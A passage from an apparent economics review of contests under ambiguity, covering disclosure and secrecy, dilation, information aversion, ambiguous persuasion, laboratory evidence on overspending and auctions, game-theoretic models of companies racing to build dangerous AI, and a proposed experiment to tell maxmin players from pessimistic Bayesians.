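The player can't infer anything from the rival's silence in this example, since a rival with a value of 900 gains nothing by disclosing it. Silence is informative if the rival's value is either 36 or 100. Without disclosure, the player assumes the worst case, an equal rival with a value of 100, and spends 25. A rival with a value of 36 then spends 5 and earns 1. If that rival proves its value, the player spends only 19.5, and the rival spends 7 and earns 2.5. The player can therefore conclude from silence that the rival's value is 100. Disclosure by the weak rival lowers total effort from 30 to 26.5, whereas disclosure by the equal rival in the example with 900 would raise it from 30 to 50.

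Emery-Xu and colleagues found a similar split among Bayesian states, where public capabilities made close rivals cut more corners and distant rivals fewer.

### Secrecy about a discovery

In a research race, a firm can also hide its success. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, study two Bayesian firms that must complete two stages of research and don't know whether the first is feasible. Research on the first stage costs money, so a firm that goes long enough without success gives up. A firm that solves the stage can disclose the solution for a reward, but its rival can then start the second stage too.

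Song and Zhao find a unique symmetric equilibrium in which a firm discloses an early success, because its rival is unlikely to quit soon and may find the solution itself. A firm that succeeds later keeps quiet and hopes its rival will become discouraged and leave.

Firms become discouraged when their beliefs change. Suppose the first stage has a 50% chance of being feasible, and each of two firms would solve a feasible stage at a rate of one a year and announce it. After half a year without an announcement, a Bayesian firm lowers its probability that the stage is feasible to 27%.

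Economists usually model a maxmin firm's beliefs by updating each prior in its set by Bayes' rule and keeping all the results, which is called prior-by-prior or full Bayesian updating. If the firm initially puts the probability that the stage is feasible between 25% and 75%, half a year of silence moves the range to between 11% and 52%. Maximum likelihood updating instead keeps only the priors that made the observed events most likely. Silence is most likely when the stage isn't feasible, so this rule keeps only the 25% prior, which updates to 11%.

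A maxmin firm acts on the low end of its range under either rule, so it would presumably give up sooner than a Bayesian who started at 50%, making secrecy more attractive to a rival that has already succeeded. Song and Zhao don't model this case.

### How a message can widen the set of beliefs

In the research race, silence shifted the range of beliefs downwards. Some news widens the range whatever its content, which economists call dilation. This can happen when the player doesn't know how reliable the source is.

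Suppose the player knows that there is an even chance of a rival who spends 25 and a rival who spends 81. It receives a report that the rival is either strong or weak. The source tells the truth with some probability q, and the player knows only that q is between 0.2 and 0.8. After a report of "strong", Bayes' rule gives the probability of a strong rival as

0.5q / (0.5q + 0.5(1 − q)) = q

After a report of "weak", the probability is 1 − q. Either way, the player knew before the report that the probability was 0.5 and now thinks it could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

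For a prize of 100, the player would spend 20.4 without the report. Whichever report it receives, its worst-case prior puts a probability of 0.8 on the strong rival, and it spends 15.5. Its expected payoff from the contest falls from 12.1 to 5.0, so it would pay up to about 7 to avoid receiving the report.

Before the report arrives, the player would plan to ignore it. If the source tells the truth half the time, the report carries no information, so no plan can guarantee an average payoff above 12.1. Spending 20.4 regardless of the report guarantees 12.1 at every value of q. But once the report arrives, a player who updates each prior abandons this plan. The player's average payoff falls to 11.7, and the rival gains. The weak rival's chance of winning rises from 55% to 62%, and the strong rival's from 80% to 84%.

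Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, tested for dilation with 91 Princeton undergraduates. Subjects stated how much they valued a bet that paid $20 on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with equal numbers of two colours. They then received a message naming the ball's colour, which was true or false depending on a chip drawn from a bag of unknown composition. Prior-by-prior and maximum likelihood updating both predict that ambiguity-averse subjects will value the bet less after either message.

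Of the 35 ambiguity-averse subjects, 57% kept the same valuation and 31% lowered it. More strongly ambiguity-averse subjects were no more likely to change their valuation. Among the 17 subjects who liked ambiguity, 59% raised their valuation, as the theory predicts.

Subjects who stuck to a plan made before receiving the message would behave this way. Shishkin and Ortoleva also suggest that people may decide whether to process information before applying any updating rule, and ignore it when it can only hurt. In the contest example, either habit would keep the player at 20.4.

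### Refusing free information

A completely reliable report can still make a maxmin player worse off by the player's own assessment. *A Test of Information Aversion* (Kops and Pasichnichenko, 2020) uses an urn of 21 balls. Five are green and marked 1, and five are blue and marked 2. The other eleven are either green and marked 3 or blue and marked 4, in unknown proportion.

A bet on "3 or 4" wins with probability 11/21, or 52%, however the eleven balls are split between 3s and 4s. If the player learns before betting that the drawn ball is green, the ball must be a 1 or a 3, and the chance of winning depends on how many balls are marked 3. A player who thinks there are between four and seven of them assumes the worst case, four, which gives a 4 in 9 chance of winning, or 44%. Learning that the ball is blue has the same effect, so either colour exposes the player to uncertainty about the split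 that did not affect the original bet. Kops and Pasichnichenko calculate that a risk-neutral maxmin player would give up €0.48 to avoid learning the colour.

In one experiment, 115 subjects could get an extra €0.50 for betting with knowledge of the colour instead of without it. Overall, 61.7% turned the offer down, including 76.9% of the ambiguity-averse subjects. The reported figures imply that about 54% of the ambiguity-neutral subjects also turned it down, although a Bayesian would never pay to avoid this kind of information. Ambiguity aversion therefore explains at most some of the refusals.

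The experiment also tested whether knowing the colour changed people's choices. About half of the ambiguity-averse subjects preferred one bet without the information and the opposite bet with it, compared with 28% of the others. Many ambiguity-averse contestants might therefore abandon a plan when news arrives, as the player in the dilation example did.

In the published version, *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion*, Pasichnichenko and Kops report that information of ambiguous reliability does not reproduce the result. This fits Shishkin and Ortoleva's finding that most ambiguity-averse subjects did not mind messages that might be false.

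### Deliberately ambiguous messages

If a vague report makes the player spend less, a rival might try to have one sent. Economists have studied this idea outside contests. Bose and Renou (2014) let a mediator send ambiguous messages to participants before an organiser allocates goods among them. Beauchêne, Li and Li (2019) let a sender commit to ambiguous messages to influence a receiver's choice. Shishkin and Ortoleva point out that the results of both papers rely on dilation.

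Cheng (2020), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, explains the gain with a politician who wants a voter to keep the status quo. The voter thinks a new policy is equally likely to turn out better or worse, prefers it on balance, and would keep the status quo only if the chance of a bad outcome were at least two thirds. The politician can commit to a trial of the policy. One trial proves the policy good a quarter of the time and otherwise raises the chance that it is bad to two thirds. With this trial, the voter keeps the status quo three quarters of the time, the most the politician can achieve with a trial of known design.

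An ambiguous trial does better. Its result is determined by whether the new policy is good or bad, but the voter doesn't know which result means which, so after either one the voter can't rule out that the policy is bad. A maxmin voter who updates prior by prior then always keeps the status quo, even though before seeing the result the same voter would have preferred always choosing the new policy.

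Cheng proves that the sender gains nothing from ambiguity if both sides follow the maxmin rule and the receiver sticks to its original plan. A sender who is less ambiguity averse than the receiver can still gain in some cases, even when the receiver keeps to its plan. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (2024) finds that an ambiguity-neutral sender and a maxmin receiver are a particularly favourable combination, and that ambiguity does not help the sender if the receiver is ambiguity neutral.

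An unreliable report helps a rival who might be much stronger than the player, as in the contest where the rival spends 25 or 81, because it discourages the player. It hurts a rival who is at most the player's equal. When the rival spends 4 or 25, the report raises the player's effort from 19.4 to 22.5, because the player's worst-case prior puts probability 0.8 on an equal rival instead of 0.5.

A contestant would also find it hard to set up such a message. In Cheng's model, the sender commits to the procedure but does not control which version of it generates the message, because the receiver could otherwise infer the version from the sender's interests. Cheng suggests letting a third party or a draw from an Ellsberg urn choose the version. A contestant who already knows its own strength and writes its own announcements has neither committed to a procedure nor given up control over the version,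 and its rival has good reason to ask why the announcement is vague.

The experimental evidence on ambiguous messages is mixed. *Reacting to ambiguous messages* (Kellner, Le Quement and Riener, 2022) found that ambiguous language significantly affected some subjects. According to Shishkin and Ortoleva, an earlier version of that study also found that subjects' reactions depended on their attitude to ambiguity. None of these experiments was a contest, so no message came from an opponent.

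### Doubt about whether the rival will stop

A rival can also conceal whether it is still racing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that develop a dangerous technology at the same speed, each until it chooses to stop for good. Further development raises a firm's profits and lowers its rival's, but it risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh cite the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too.

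If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would want to stop against a rival that stood still. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

If the news arrives after a random delay, a firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices. When the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes, although there are others in which they stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with a discount rate of 10% a year, the average delay would have to exceed 15 years for the racing equilibrium to exist.

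Doubt about the rival's rationality does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm think that its rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops. In the same example, with an average delay of two years, their formulas give three outcomes:

| Probability that the rival is rational | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| About 9% to 17% | Stop at once in one equilibrium, race until disaster in another |
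| Above about 17% | Stop at once in one equilibrium; in every other, the chance that both race forever has an upper limit, which falls as the probability rises |

The limit in the last row is weak when the rival is unlikely to be rational. At a 20% probability that the rival is rational, the chance that two rational firms both race forever can be as high as about 71%. The limit falls to about 24% at a probability of 30% and about 4% at 50%.

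Faster news about a rival can make a race harder to stop, unless the news is very fast. At a probability of about 8%, firms can agree to stop together when the average delay is longer than about 2.3 years. With a shorter delay, each would rather keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and the agreement collapses. Stopping first and relying on the rival to follow is worthwhile only when the delay is below about seven months.

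In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm puts a single known probability on its rival being rational, so the firms are not maxmin players. Each firm also knows exactly how advanced its rival is as long as both are racing. The model's results therefore do not show how ambiguity aversion changes a race, or whether firms should reveal their strength.

Their formulas do allow a rough calculation for a maxmin firm. The more likely the rival is to be crazy, the lower the firm's payoff from stopping and from waiting to see whether the rival stops, so its worst case is the lowest probability of a rational rival that it considers possible. A firm whose best guess is 50%, but which can't rule out 5%, would race until disaster in the example with a two-year delay. If it can't rule out zero, no monitoring, however fast, would persuade it to stop first, because stopping against a crazy rival gives it a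 lower payoff than continuing to race. To persuade such a firm, the rival has to provide evidence that it is willing to stop, not just faster news of whether it has.

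## What experiments show about effort against unknown rivals

In a lottery contest between equals, uncertainty about the rival can lower a maxmin player's effort below the Nash prediction but cannot raise it above. Laboratory subjects usually spend more than the Nash prediction, even when they are told exactly how strong their rivals are.

### Why subjects overspend

In a typical experiment, subjects receive some money, spend part of it on tickets for a prize and keep the rest. Kelsey and Melkonyan note that average spending is regularly well above the Nash prediction, in some experiments by so much that subjects lose money on average, and that subjects in the same contest regularly choose very different amounts. Experimenters also find overspending in all-pay auctions with more than two players, but not always in those with two.

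Kelsey and Melkonyan attribute overspending to optimism rather than fear of a strong rival. They cite experiments by Halevy (2007) and Ivanov (2011) as evidence that a substantial share of subjects are optimists. But optimism can't explain overspending between two equal players, because no belief about the rival can justify more than the Nash effort.

Economists have also proposed that subjects enjoy winning for its own sake, or that they are spiteful and dislike seeing the rival earn money. Suppose two players compete for a prize of 100 and would each spend 25 if they cared only about their own earnings. If winning gives each player extra pleasure worth 50, both spend 37.5. They also spend 37.5 each if they don't enjoy winning but dislike each unit the rival earns half as much as they like earning a unit themselves. An experimenter could separate the two motives by offering a prize of zero,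 because players who enjoy winning would still spend 12.5 each, while spiteful players would spend nothing.

Mistakes would also raise the average, because a subject with 100 to spend can err much further above 25 than below it. One who picks an amount at random spends 50 on average. Mistakes would explain the wide variation too. *Selection in Contests* gives this view some support. In that experiment, contestants under selection pressure, who had to compete with new entrants to survive, competed less intensely, lasted longer and earned more per round. Contestants without that pressure played more erratically and competed too hard.

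Another possible explanation for overspending is that subjects misjudge probabilities. Kelsey and Melkonyan contrast their model with one by Baharad and Nitzan, in which contestants overspend in large contests because they overestimate their chances of winning. In Kelsey and Melkonyan's model, overspending peaks at an intermediate number of contestants, so an experimenter could compare the two models by varying that number. The experimenter would also have to ask subjects how little they thought a rival might spend, since the peak depends on that belief.

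### When players can see the rival's effort

In a set of two-player contests, subjects spent more when one moved first and the other saw the choice than when both moved at once. The Nash prediction is 25 in either case for a prize of 100. Kelsey and Melkonyan take this difference as support for their model. They reason that ambiguity lowers effort in two-player contests, and that seeing the rival's spending removes most of the ambiguity.

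The full design points to a different explanation. Subjects played 30 rounds, and in each round they could spend up to 100 on coloured balls in a raffle for 100. The experimenters varied the order of moves, whether subjects kept the same partner, and whether a coin toss awarded the prize if nobody bought a ball. Spending fell below the prediction only when subjects moved at the same time, kept the same partner and could rely on the coin toss. Otherwise, they overspent.

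These are the conditions under which two people can learn to cooperate. If both buy nothing, each expects 50 from the coin toss, compared with 25 in equilibrium. Ambiguity explains the pattern less well. Strangers who move at the same time should have at least as much doubt about each other as regular partners, yet they overspent. Subjects also overspent when they moved in turn but the second mover didn't learn what the first had spent, and so knew no more than in a simultaneous contest. Among strangers, spending was if anything slightly lower when the second mover could see the first mover's choice. Removing doubt should also raise spending only to the equilibrium level of 25.

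### Bidding against unknown values

Chen and colleagues varied ambiguity directly in auctions with 160 University of Michigan students. They ran 20 sessions of 30 rounds, half with first-price auctions and half with second-price auctions. Each auction had two bidders, each with a private value between 1 and 100. The computer drew every value from either a "low" distribution, which puts a value in the bottom half three times out of four, or a "high" one, which puts it in the top half three times out of four. All subjects knew both distributions, but only those in half the sessions knew that the chance of the low one was 70%.

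The beliefs matter most to a bidder with a high value. The table gives the equilibrium bid of a risk-neutral bidder who values the object at 100.

| Bidder's belief about the rival's value | First-price bid |
|---|---|
| Certainly from the high distribution (maxmin, if no mixture is ruled out) | 62.5 |
| Even odds | 50 |
| 70% chance of the low distribution (the informed subjects) | 45 |
| Certainly from the low distribution | 37.5 |

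A maxmin bidder without the 70% figure should therefore bid more than an informed one, and so should a Bayesian who assumes even odds. In the experiment, subjects without the figure bid less. The difference was significant over the first five rounds (one-sided p = 0.012) but not over all 30 (p = 0.133), perhaps because subjects learned from the results. Chen and colleagues conclude that the bids fit ambiguity loving rather than ambiguity aversion.

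The evidence for that is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Their model predicts that ambiguity affects only bidders with values above 50. Below that point, a change in belief multiplies the chance of winning at every bid by the same factor, so the best bid stays the same. In the first round, the gap appeared among high values (p = 0.022). Over the first five rounds, it was significant among low values (p = 0.038), where the model predicts no effect, but not among high values (p = 0.310).

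Chen and colleagues also report a referee's suggestion that subjects were pessimists who reasoned naively. A subject who expects bad luck may think that their own values will come from the low distribution. Since the rival is in the same position, the subject expects the rival's values to be low as well, and bids less. An ordinary Bayesian could bid the same way. In the model of Bayesian learning that Chen and colleagues fitted, the average starting belief gave the low distribution a probability of about 84%.

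In the second-price auctions, where a bidder's best bid doesn't depend on beliefs about rivals, ambiguity had no significant effect. Subjects often bid more than the object was worth to them, and did so more in later rounds. This suggests some overbidding isn't caused by doubt about rivals.

Stong, by contrast, holds that ambiguity aversion is consistent with much of the experimental work on contests. Stong's predictions concern all-pay auctions, so Chen and colleagues' first-price data don't contradict them directly. But the data do make ambiguity aversion a less convincing explanation, because it should raise first-price bids and they show no sign of that.

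Explaining overspending by ambiguity faces two further difficulties. As Chen and colleagues note, auction experiments often tell subjects how the computer draws rivals' values. Stong's ambiguity concerns that distribution, so subjects who know it don't face this ambiguity, though they may still doubt how rivals will behave. The effect can also be small. In the example with evenly spread values, ambiguity raises average all-pay spending by at most 3%, far too little to explain large overspending.

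### Doubt about people and doubt about urns

People may respond differently to uncertainty about a rival than to uncertainty about which ball will be drawn, as in Ellsberg's bets. Holm and co-authors tested this in China in 2013 with a random sample of chief executives and a comparison group. According to Brock and Koch (2021), in *Entrepreneurial Motive, Ambiguity Attitudes and Willingness to Compete*, the executives were more willing than the comparison group to compete with several others and more tolerant of the uncertainty that comes with trusting someone. The groups didn't differ in their tolerance of uncertainty that came from nature.

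Measuring only attitudes to urns would therefore have missed the difference that matters for competition. But the experiment compares groups, so it doesn't show whether a given person is more averse to ambiguity about people than about urns. Brock and Koch add that the experiment's measure of ambiguity aversion doesn't control for risk aversion.

Brock and Koch ran an experiment, which they describe as work in progress, with entrepreneurs and others in Albania and Kosovo. Subjects chose between a sure payment and a gamble whose payoff depended on how many of the other four people in their group chose to gamble. They guessed how many would, and then received a message that their guess was right or wrong. The message was meant to raise or lower their confidence in judging rivals before they chose again.

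The message had no overall effect on willingness to compete. Among people who had started a business because they had no other way to earn a living, a positive message increased willingness to compete in those who were "a-insensitive", meaning that they give too much weight to unlikely events and too little to likely ones when the probabilities are unknown. Because the overall effect was null, this subgroup result needs replication before anyone relies on it. Ambiguity aversion didn't distinguish entrepreneurs from other people.

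If a-insensitivity is common, a player's attitude to ambiguity will depend on its chances of winning. Chen and colleagues mention earlier studies in which subjects preferred the unknown urn when the known one offered only a small chance of winning. A contestant who will probably lose may likewise prefer not to know the odds, while a favourite may dislike not knowing them. The maxmin rule cannot represent this pattern, but the neo-additive beliefs in Kelsey and Melkonyan's model can.

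Confidence matters more when skill decides the outcome. Brock and Koch describe an experiment by Gutierrez and co-authors (2020) in which overrating their own ability led students to enter a market, but only when the result depended on ability rather than luck.

### An AI race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* studies the choice between speed and safety. The experimenters recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each person played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each company chose either safe development, which moved it forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and also paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the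 prize.

An unsafe choice put only the player who made it at risk, and only if that player won or tied. The player then lost everything with a probability equal to its share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices from round 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Before collecting data, the experimenters predicted that people would play safer at 90% than at 60%, and that people's choices would correlate with their attitudes to risk. The data supported neither prediction. In a 10% condition added later, people chose unsafe development significantly more often.

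The payoffs help explain why the maximum risk made so little difference. If a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safe, a player who also plays safe ties and earns 59. A player who makes a single unsafe choice wins outright, but risks losing everything. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, the chance of that loss is only 10%, and the player expects to earn about 99.

The experimenters then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was imitation. In the simplest regression that included the previous round's choices, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the rival had made one in that round. In the type of regression they had planned in advance, the effect was weaker and fell just short of significance.

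The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but the estimate was barely significant in one specification (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect reversed, and players further ahead were more likely to choose unsafe development again. The experimenters interpret the pattern as fear of falling behind. The rules also give a trailing player a financial reason to gamble, because a player who loses the race never suffers the setback.

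None of this tests worst-case beliefs. Players saw the rival's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and position after every round, and both companies had the same abilities. They were unsure only of the rival's next move and when the race would end, though they knew the probability of its ending. The setback also hurt only the player responsible, so the experiment doesn't test how people behave when a rival's carelessness endangers them too.

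### Telling a maxmin player from a pessimist

An experiment on worst-case beliefs has to vary what subjects know about the rival's strength and keep everything else the same. Observing effort alone isn't enough to identify these beliefs, because a maxmin player often exerts the same effort as a Bayesian who assigns a high probability to a strong rival.

Auction researchers face the same problem. *Empirical Relevance of Ambiguity in First Price Auction Models* shows that an analyst can't use bids to tell maxmin bidders from expected-utility bidders, even if the number of bidders changes at random, without also assuming a particular form of risk aversion. With that assumption, the analyst can recover the distribution of rivals' values that bidders act on, but a Bayesian who wrongly believed in that distribution would place the same bids.

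Bets on the rival's type, as in the earlier lottery example, would settle the question. Suppose subjects compete for a prize of 100 against an automated rival, so they have nobody to spite or collude with. A chip drawn from a bag of 100 determines whether the rival is weak or strong. In one condition, subjects know that half the chips make the rival strong. In the other, they know only that between 25 and 75 do. Each subject plays both conditions, so a taste for winning affects effort in both and doesn't distort the comparison much.

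The experimenter also offers two bets, one that pays 100 if the rival is strong and one that pays 100 if it is weak. For each bet, the subject names the known chance of winning 100 that would be just as good. Brock and Koch use this method, called matching probabilities. Because the bet and the known chance both pay either 100 or nothing, the answer doesn't depend on the subject's attitude to risk. The table shows the predictions for the condition with the unknown bag.

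| Player | Effort, rival spends 4 or 25 | Effort, rival spends 25 or 81 | Chance that matches the bet on "strong" | Chance that matches the bet on "weak" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian at even odds | 19.4 | 20.4 | 50% | 50% |
| Pessimistic Bayesian | 21.9 | 16.6 | 75% | 25% |
| Maxmin | 21.9 | 16.6 | 25% | 25% |

A Bayesian's two matching chances always add up to 100%, however pessimistic the Bayesian is, while the maxmin player's add up to 50%. Using two pairs of rivals also helps rule out the simpler explanation that subjects spend less whenever they feel confused. In that case ambiguity would lower their effort against both pairs, whereas the maxmin rule predicts a rise against one pair and a fall against the other.

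The experimenter should fill a separate bag for each task, so that subjects can't use one bet to hedge another or the contest. Subjects should also learn no results until the end, or they will start to work out what is in the bags. The sample would have to be large, because the predicted changes in effort are only about 2.5 and 4 units, much smaller than the differences between subjects in contest experiments.

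To test doubt about people, the experimenter could replace the bag with the recorded choices of earlier participants. Subjects would be more averse to ambiguity about people than about bags if their two matching probabilities added up to less for people.

The same method would work in the AI race. Suppose the race lasts exactly nine rounds, the maximum risk is 60%, and the rival is an automated player that always plays safe or always plays unsafe. A chip from the unknown bag decides which, and subjects see neither the rival's progress nor their own earnings until the end. A Bayesian who thinks the two rivals equally likely does best by choosing unsafe development once. This beats the safe rival, loses to the unsafe one, and earns about 55 on average. A maxmin player gives the unsafe rival a three-quarters chance. One unsafe choice is then worth about 31 and nine are worth about 33, so the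 maxmin player never plays safe. A pessimistic Bayesian would do the same, so the experimenter would again need the bets to tell the two apart.
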